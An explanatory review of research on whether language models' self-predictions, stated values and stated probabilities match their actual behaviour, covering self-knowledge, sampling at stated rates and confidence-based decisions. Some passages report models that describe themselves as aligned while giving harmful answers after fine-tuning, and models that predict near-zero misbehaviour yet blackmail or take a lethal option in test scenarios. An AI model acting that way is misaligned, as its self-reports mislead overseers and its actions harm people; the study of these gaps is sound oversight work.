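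If both models had relied only on the training examples, neither should have consistently predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Binder and colleagues therefore concluded that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour. In a further experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour without training it on new self-descriptions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

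The training also improved predictions of frequency. On one task, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the model trained to predict another model. The researchers measured the predicted frequencies by asking for a prediction 20 times and counting the answers, not by asking for a percentage, so a model that learns to predict "a" in 14 of 20 runs may not get better at writing "70%".

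*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than a second model can simply because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. The second model, trained on a finite set of examples, may never learn all of the first model's habits. The objection is fair for the comparison between models, but it explains less well why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour.

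Models have since shown this advantage without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, models had to predict a particular word in their next reply, predict their judgement on an ethical dilemma, identify which question had led to one of their replies, or guess a secret word from their own clues. They did better on their own outputs than other models did (p = 0.021). On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's quick predictions were closer than its quick answers to the probabilities it gave after reasoning. Only the first task compares a prediction with something like an action.

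Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", the behaviour in the main example. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's behaviour and was right 76.5% of the time. The models did no better than simple guessing when predicting properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

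### Models that report their own misbehaviour

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make a model behave badly and change how it describes itself. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code or take large risks could describe these habits, though their training included no such descriptions. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, extended this to behaviour that spreads beyond the training examples. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, another model graded their responses and the models rated themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

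| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The models can't all have been repeating a fixed description of AI assistants, because versions of the same model rated themselves differently, mostly in line with their behaviour. But the levels did not always match. After retraining on correct trivia answers, the self-rating fell most of the way back to normal, while the models remained much more harmful than they had originally been. Neither score is a probability of acting, since the researchers graded only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt.

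Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour depends on the training data. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials, and their responses were often harmful. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, yet in ten runs they gave at least one harmful response to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions respectively.

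The results on insecure code are less contradictory than they seem, because the forced choice missed a change that appeared on the graded scale. The three Qwen versions that described themselves as "aligned" rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on the graded scale, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. The GPT-4.1 versions trained on insecure code had an average rating in the same range, 0.36.

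It is unclear whether such ratings require self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to play a malicious character could call itself malicious because the character would, without having any access to its own behaviour. The rating could still be a useful warning, but the model trained on bad legal advice shows why a developer shouldn't treat a good self-description as evidence of safety.

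### Stated preferences

Stated preferences can predict some behaviour very well. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models to choose between all pairs of 72 entities and, in separate queries, to say which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about less preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

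The link between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour weakened as tasks became less like the original question. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear effect. None showed an effect on complex tasks with tools. Giving donation advice is nearly the same act as stating a preference, so the high correlations there show consistency between two similar judgements more than an ability to forecast a different kind of act.

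Studies of broader values have had mixed results. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, found that rankings of models' values sometimes predicted behaviour in ordinary settings, but not consistently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the last round of games, where no later moves could complicate the comparison. The predictions differed from the choices most consistently on how much money the model won for itself.

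The answers that researchers allow can also change how closely a model's stated values appear to match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values their choices favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to choose one of two values every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for a large Llama model. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, because only firm preferences still counted. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation for many models to zero or below, because so few choices remained.

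The same may apply to percentages. If a prompt accepts only a number, a model with no definite tendency still has to give a number, and the reader can't tell it from one that reflects a definite tendency.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies measure different things, and three of the differences seem to matter most.

Binder and colleagues asked about one reply to one prompt, which the model could read while making its prediction. They suggest that the model may work out its reply internally and then report a property of that reply. How often a model gives in across a subject depends on many prompts and replies, and no single calculation inside the network produces that rate. But even when the models in the pushback test could see the exact items, they had almost no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They had to anticipate their responses to a later objection, and many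 of the items that are hard for one model are hard for all of them.

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in how harmful they were, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations for one model at a time. A self-rating might be sensitive enough to show that training has badly damaged a model, but not to show whether the model is more likely to give in on law or on algebra.

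The wording of the question also matters, because asking about lying or blackmail invites a denial in a way that asking about the second character of a reply or a preference between charities does not. A flat 0% hides any differences between situations that the model might otherwise have reported.

The positive results make it more plausible that models have some usable information about themselves, which researchers might elicit by asking about particular items, offering comparisons or sampling many predictions. None of these results supports taking at face value a model's statement that it has a 3.7% chance of giving in to a user.

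### Specific intentions and broad traits

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model's self-reports predict its behaviour better when the questions are specific. Broad personality questionnaires include statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, the traits these questionnaires measure rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour. Questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains actions by intentions, name the act and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

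The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, how far the model went along with others, stereotyped associations, and the model's confidence in its answers. The researchers call the last of these honesty, but it bears only indirectly on actions such as lying. They repeated each test under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and wording, and checked whether a model's behaviour changed in line with its ratings.

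| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

These figures are for the specific questions. The broad traits had correlations of at most 0.07 with the first three tasks, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

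When the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in separate conversations, models' ratings of how much they go along with others no longer correlated with their behaviour. The ratings were fairly stable between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but the behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire had changed what the models did next. The good match within one conversation was therefore partly self-fulfilling, and it is weak evidence of how a model behaves with a user who never asks about its intentions. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar lack of correlation (0.03) for direct self-report in the pushback test.

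Kocielnik and colleagues report that the link between stated intentions and stereotyped associations survived the separation, but models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. A developer who knew about this reversal could still use the statements to predict behaviour, but taking them literally would be misleading.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link between self-description and behaviour across conversations. These totals count the reversed result on stereotypes as a success because the researchers had expected it. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more varied and more stable, but it didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

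Asking about behaviour typical of language models doesn't solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new statements on subjects such as excessive agreement and unnecessary refusals. The models described themselves consistently, but wordiness was the only trait in the questionnaire for which their descriptions matched their behaviour. The questions may need to describe a situation as specific as the behaviour being measured, as they did in the card game.

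### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models to predict their own answers. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories and measured how much more readily each model endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting it. They trained each model to state how often it would answer "yes" to a group of similar questions, using its measured rates as the correct answers. They then tested it on 40 categories left out of training.

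| Model | Correlation with its own behaviour before training | Correlation with its new behaviour after training | Correlation with its old behaviour after training | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

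All four models' predictions improved, but training on the old rates also changed the models' behaviour, because the same network produces both the predictions and the answers. A prediction that was right when the researchers collected the training data may therefore be wrong after training. Qwen's predictions, for example, fitted its behaviour before training (0.95) better than its behaviour afterwards (0.85).

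Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its earlier behaviour. Their figures don't support this, because Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. The change could still be a problem for a developer who wanted to learn about the original model, because the developer now has a different one.

In principle, researchers could measure the new behaviour, train on it and repeat until the predictions and behaviour stopped changing. Gemma was close to that point after one round. But a model could also reach it by becoming easier to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports on the discrimination test improved by 0.41, while predictions based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.12. Gemma had become more typical, so Blandfort and Pawar attribute only the remaining 0.29 to self-knowledge.

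The improvement was also narrow, since the models did not become consistently better at predicting their accuracy or how often they would give in to pushback. The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' type of training, which teaches a model to predict its reply to one prompt. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

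Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that information about the next reply is already present in the network when it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the answer. A rate across many situations would not be present in this way, and the model would have to memorise it for each type of question. This would explain why both kinds of training worked on the task they taught but did not carry over to others.

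### The digits of a self-prediction

The predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected are whole-number percentages, so they have no decimals to test. They did not report a test of rounding these numbers further, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect. An average absolute error of 25 points means an average squared error of at least 0.0625. Rounding evenly spread predictions to the nearest 5 points adds about 0.0002, or a third of one per cent of that minimum. Rounding does not change the predictions of a model that always writes 0%.

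The measured rates are too coarse to check the finer digits of a prediction. A rate measured from 20 answers can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, so it can't distinguish a prediction of 4% from one of 3.7%.

In the scenarios about serious misbehaviour (blackmail, leaking and letting someone die), models that had read the full scenario still predicted a close to 0% chance of misbehaving almost every time, but some of them took the lethal option in up to 85% of runs. These errors were too large to fix by rounding the predictions, even to the nearest power of ten.

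Averages might contain finer information than single answers. When models saw the exact items, each prediction for a subject was the average of 20 predictions, and such an average can distinguish subjects to which a model would give the same number if asked for only one. Blandfort and Pawar have published both the predictions and the measured rates, so other researchers could round these averages and rescore them without running the models again.

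## Whether models act at the rates they state

A language model's sampler picks its output at random, using probabilities set by the network. A model that plans to answer "A" 70% of the time will therefore do so only if its network gives "A" a probability of 0.7. To test whether models can do this, researchers write a distribution into the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and ask for one answer. The distribution is a plan for the model to carry out, not a forecast of what it will do. The researchers repeat the prompt in hundreds of separate conversations and compare the share of As with 70%.

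Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether GPT-4o gives answers at the rates a prompt specifies, using 200 calls per prompt at temperature one. When the prompt called for 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A all 200 times. With the percentages swapped, it answered B all 200 times. Another prompt called for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, but never 2, 3 or 4. The model answered 1 every time, which satisfied the ban on the middle numbers but not the even split.

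Jang and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the share of calls that gave outcome x, and Q(x) is the requested probability. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If the target is 70/30 and the answers split 100/0, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30, so 30% of the answers would have to change to match the target.

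A model that always gives the answer with the highest requested probability has a distance of 1 minus that probability. This is 0.80 for five equally likely answers, but only 0.037 if the model is supposed to take an action 3.7% of the time but never does. When one answer has most of the requested probability, a small distance is therefore no evidence that the model can randomise.

### Describing and sampling

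GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 across five targets (an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options). Giving the same most likely answer every time would have scored 0.54. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers in one reply, or for the probabilities themselves, the average fell to 0.03. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 over 200 draws.

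The contrast is not very surprising, because the prompts contained the target and the model could copy it. The lists weren't random either, since their items came in nearly the same order each time. When the list had only one item, the original failure returned. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) likewise attributes the partial success of long lists to models correcting their earlier choices.

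A test with opinion surveys is more convincing, since the prompts didn't give the answer. GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, and its estimates were on average a distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it instead answered as 100 simulated respondents, one per call, the pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46. In a sample of 100 pairs of respondent and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 repeats. For two small Qwen models, the distances between the distribution each model described and its own pooled answers were 0.51 and 0.56. However, the models were describing the public, not how they themselves tend to act.

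Changing the prompt barely improved GPT-4o's sampling. Jang and colleagues told the model about its bias, showed it example draws and asked it to reason step by step, but no version brought the average distance below 0.43. One prompt gave a valid method: write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it is below 0.7. On the 70/30 task, every number the model wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the correct answer under the method was always A. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar biases in random strings that models write for themselves, and proposes comparing two such strings to reduce them.

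### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

The sampler turns the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If two answers have logits that differ by g, their odds at temperature T are

odds = e^(g / T)

For the 70/30 prompt, Jang and colleagues measured a logit gap of 14.75, which gives odds of about 2.5 million to one at a temperature of 1. A 70/30 split, with odds of 7 to 3, would require a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, where the odds are still about 1,600 to one. Without the instruction to split 70/30, the gap was 6.5, so asking for the split made the model more deterministic.

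Raising the temperature can help when the gaps are smaller. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 sampling problems and counted how many each model passed, applying a lenient statistical test to 100 replies per problem. On the text and code problems, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% at a temperature of 0.1 and 40% at 1.2. Across all the problems, at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. With only two replies per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98%, so anyone who reads only a few replies is unlikely to notice the failure.

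### The link to post-training

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into an assistant through several stages of post-training. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

OLMo-2's developers published the model at every stage of training, so the increase could be tracked. The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much each would increase the distance alone. More training doesn't necessarily increase it, since a Qwen2.5 model with extra training on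 code and other ordinary text scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the assistants' included none, which could have distorted the comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed and added post-training's changes to the base model's weights in steps. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, and to 0.519 when the researchers made the changes a quarter larger. This is good evidence that post-training contributes to the problem, at least in small models. But Llama's distance on the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so post-training doesn't worsen every case.

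Other studies mostly agree. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made number choices less uniform in all 15 usable pairs of models. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked for a random digit and found that Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base version gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Abaskohi and colleagues write that instruction tuning slightly improved the pass rates of three small models, but their results by category imply that it lowered the rates of two of them. Qwen3.5-2B's rate fell from about 17% to 13%.

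Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers encourages this collapse. That seems plausible, because a grader who sees one reply at a time cannot favor a model that answers A 70% of the time over one that always answers A.

### Newer models and random-number tools

Jang and colleagues repeated the sampling test on five other models:

| Model | Distance on the 70/30 target | Average over five targets |
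|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 did best, but it still missed three of the five targets by more than 0.20. All five additional models could produce accurate lists.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt named two letters and asked the model to answer with one of them at a given probability between 1% and 99%. The models reasoned before answering. In half the tests they could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, but they had to decide how to use it. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between requested and measured rates over nine requested probabilities.

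| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Without the tool, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. The models therefore chose letters with requested probabilities of 1%, 10%, 25% and 33% about 0% of the time. How much likelier one letter was had almost no effect. Rounding every requested probability to 0% or 100% would have predicted the models' choices far better than taking it literally.

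Reasoning doesn't solve this. When Qwen3.8 had to answer immediately, its average error was 9.1 points, half as large as with reasoning. Showing the models their earlier choices helped some of them match the overall rate, but they did so by adjusting later choices to reach the right count instead of making each choice independently. When the prompt asked for a letter one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. With independent draws, this would happen in about 12 of the 48.

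A random-number tool works because a model can turn a random number into a choice with ordinary arithmetic. Gu and colleagues found that all but the smallest Qwen3 models could convert a supplied random number into an even choice among ten digits. Letting a model write its own sampling code is less reliable. When Gemini models did this, the environment that ran the code kept producing the same result, apparently because it restarted the random-number generator from the same point each time. Gu and colleagues had to tell the models to set a new starting point, for example from the clock, and some didn't always comply.

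### Rates that models work out for themselves

In most of these tests the researchers chose the rate. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, also gave models a genetics problem in which the models had to work out the rate themselves. A fragment of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. To keep the final counts representative, a model should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models concluded this in their reasoning, then chose A in almost none of the runs.

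Foster found the same gap in a game where one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by avoiding a match. Predictable players can be exploited, so the best strategy is to choose randomly, with the right probability for each option. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies from versions of the game with a larger prize for one kind of match. In each, the model calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single choice.

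Offering the models a random-number tool didn't always help in the game, because nothing in the prompt told them to randomise. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. A company that wants a model to audit 10% of invoices at random should therefore require the model to draw a random number, or have ordinary software select the invoices.

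### Training models to sample what they state

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to correct the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, through training. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's token probability for heads was 67.8% before training and 4.1% after.

Their method adapts a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a group of replies to one prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A single score for how well the whole group matches the target would be useless here, because every reply would be exactly average. Arabi and colleagues instead score each reply separately:

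1. The model produces 64 replies to a prompt that specifies a distribution.
2. For each reply, the method calculates how often the other 63 gave the same outcome.
3. It subtracts this share from the outcome's target probability and doubles the result.
4. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score.
5. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

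Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model writes A 60 times and B 4 times. Each A scores 2 × (0.7 − 59/63) = −0.47, and each B scores 2 × (0.3 − 3/63) = 0.50. Subtracting the average score of −0.41 gives final scores of −0.06 for A and 0.92 for B, so training makes B more likely. On average, training reduces the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target, apart from a small bias towards concentrating on fewer outcomes.

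The formula also suggests that this training wouldn't work on a model that almost always gives the same answer. If all 64 replies are A, they all get the same score, and subtracting the average leaves each with zero, so the model learns nothing. A model with odds of 2.5 million to one, like GPT-4o on the 70/30 prompt, would almost never write B. Developers would first have to make its answers more varied, for instance by sampling at a much higher temperature during training.

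Arabi and colleagues report how much the total variation distance exceeded what a perfect sampler would get by chance. Excluding one family of distributions with many rare outcomes, training removed 79% of this excess on the training targets and 67% on the same kinds of distribution with new settings. On five unfamiliar kinds, it removed only 36%, leaving a median excess of 0.38. The model's draws from some common distributions, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips, remained far too spread out.

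Training on opinion surveys and draws of coloured balls removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new prompts of the same types, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, the exam questions used in the pushback test, by 2.1 points. Training the model directly on the target probabilities made it fit the original set of distributions better, but lowered its MMLU score by 10 points. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of direct training improved sampling in 12 models from four families, including on kinds of distribution absent from their training.

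Training can leave large relative errors in the rates of rare actions. The coin's 4.1% rate of heads is much closer to 0.5% than 67.8% was, but it is still about eight times the target and would produce about 41 heads in 1,000 flips instead of 5. The training reduces a squared difference, which gives little weight to errors of a few percentage points, as the Brier score does. A developer who wanted a model to act 0.5% of the time would do better to give it a random-number tool.

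### What this means for a forecast

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use the term "probabilistic miscalibration" for a mismatch between the rates a model states and the rates at which it acts. They distinguish this from misplaced confidence in answers, and argue that it undermines any system that treats written probabilities as a guide to how a model will sample. This is right if the system relies on the model to carry out a requested rate, because a model can write "I will do this 30% of the time" and then never do it.

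A model that fails to act at a requested rate may still forecast its ordinary choices correctly. When asked to answer A 70% of the time, GPT-4o always answered A, which made its behaviour very easy to predict. The correct forecast was 100%, and for the models that never resorted to blackmail it was 0%. Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' self-predictions are weak is separate evidence, because they compared forecasts with what models did when nobody had asked for a particular rate.

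An intermediate forecast that covers a range of situations can also be correct for a model that never randomises. When the prizes in Foster's game were balanced, Gemma 4, as the player trying to match, chose the action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. A forecast of 50% would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the right forecast for any single prompt was 0% or 100%.

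A 3.7% chance of giving in to pushback could be correct in the same way if the model always gave in to 37 of 1,000 objections and never to the other 963.

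## Whether decisions follow the confidence and beliefs a model states

A probability can guide a choice without setting how often to act. A doctor who gives a patient a 60% chance of kidney disease orders a test if that risk is high enough to justify the cost, rather than ordering it 60% of the time. Most experiments on whether models' decisions follow their stated probabilities similarly use probabilities about a patient, a game, a future event or the correctness of an answer, not about the model's own behaviour.

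### The threshold for acting

Suppose a missed case of kidney disease costs twice as much as an unnecessary test. If the probability of disease is p, ordering the test costs 1 − p on average, and not ordering it costs 2p. Ordering is cheaper when

1 − p < 2p, or p > 1/3

Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 2 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. A model that states a 60% probability and declines to order the test accepts an expected loss of 1.2 instead of 0.4, so its decision is inconsistent with its stated probability. More generally, if a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, ordering the test is the better choice when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4 and 5% for r = 19.

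Whether a model's decision is inconsistent with its stated probability depends on how bad it considers each kind of error. If it treated a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed case, its threshold for acting would be two thirds, and it could reasonably state 60% and decline to act. Researchers therefore have to specify in the prompt how bad each error is, or use a test that works for any weighting of the errors.

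Extra digits rarely affect such a decision. With a threshold of one third, 60% and 61.3% lead to the same choice. Rounding 34% to 30% changes the choice but does little harm, because the expected loss is 0.68 for declining and 0.66 for ordering.

The loss from rounding can also be averaged over many thresholds. Suppose the threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss from a false alarm is t, and the loss from a missed case is 1 − t. The average loss from acting on a stated probability p is then p²/2 if the patient is healthy and (1 − p)²/2 if the patient is ill. This is half the Brier score, so rounding affects these decisions as little as it affects the score. *BAS* proposes a related measure, which adds up the results of answering or abstaining over a range of thresholds.

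### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put the costs in the prompt. Ten models could answer an exam question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. A model with confidence c should answer if

c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 10, since answering would lose 1.2 points on average.

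Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, because the penalty is not evidence about which answer is right. On a very difficult exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, but only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence called for. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

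The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with ones made by applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence. On the difficult exam, all ten models' scores improved. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the confidence was useful. But every score was still below the zero a model would get by always abstaining, so much of the gain could come from answering less.

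Models don't always lean towards answering. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for help that was certain to lower their score.

### Bets, searches and objections

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They took each model's probability both from the number it wrote and from its token probabilities, then asked it to bet at the site's current odds. A model that gives an event 60% when the odds imply 40% should bet on the event. No model chose the side that matched its belief more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time.

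Most of the models could do the task. In a warm-up with a fair coin and unfair odds, six of the seven always picked the right side. The bets on real events weren't random either, since the models mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the betting goal.

Revising a forecast after seeing the odds can be sensible, because the odds are evidence, but it doesn't explain bets on the wrong side. A model that moved from 60% towards the market's 40% and stopped at 50% would still have a reason to bet on the event. It would have a reason to bet against the event only if it ended up below 40%.

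In the second experiment, Pal and colleagues offered the models a search tool that would reliably return correct answers to trivia questions, to use only if they were unsure. A score from −1 to +1 measured whether the models searched less often as their confidence rose. Most scores were positive but well below 1. For Mistral's written confidence, the score was close to zero.

In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, but again the link was only moderate. It was strongest for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers measured confidence here using token probabilities and repeated sampling, so the result doesn't show whether the percentage a model states would predict which answers it gives up.

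Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. A developer can't assume that a model with well-calibrated confidence will act on it.

The betting experiment in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) looks more encouraging. Models bet invented coins while judging other models' work on 100 mathematics and logic questions. Judgments backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for those backed by under 1,000. This doesn't contradict the results on Metaculus questions, because Todasco used bet size as the measure of confidence and checked it against the truth, whereas Pal and colleagues checked bets against a belief the model had given separately.

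### Two tests that work for any costs

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that researchers can use without knowing how a model values each outcome. The tests require only the assumption that a rational model would tend to choose actions that look better given its belief, though its choices may be partly random.

The first test is whether the model's action adds any information about the outcome once its stated probability is known. If p is the stated probability and A the action, it should not:

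P(ill | p, A) = P(ill | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of illness, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill and 50 as healthy. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second are ill, the 40% is perfectly calibrated. But the diagnoses separate patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 20% risk, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

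The second test is whether choices move steadily with belief. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, the condition is

Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ

Here qₐ(p) is how often the model takes action a when it states p, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Suppose dₐ is 0 for diagnosing health, 0.5 for making no diagnosis and 1 for diagnosing illness. Suppose also that when the model states a 20% probability of illness, it chooses these actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The sum of qₐ(p)dₐ is then 0.2. If it chooses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it states 60%, the sum rises to 0.75, so its choices have moved in the right direction.

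The researchers divided the stated probabilities into five groups and looked for any values of d that would make the sum rise from each group to the next. Because they didn't fix these values, the test is lenient. A model that diagnosed people as healthy more often as its stated risk rose would also pass, because the researchers could find values that imply a preference for misdiagnosing people.

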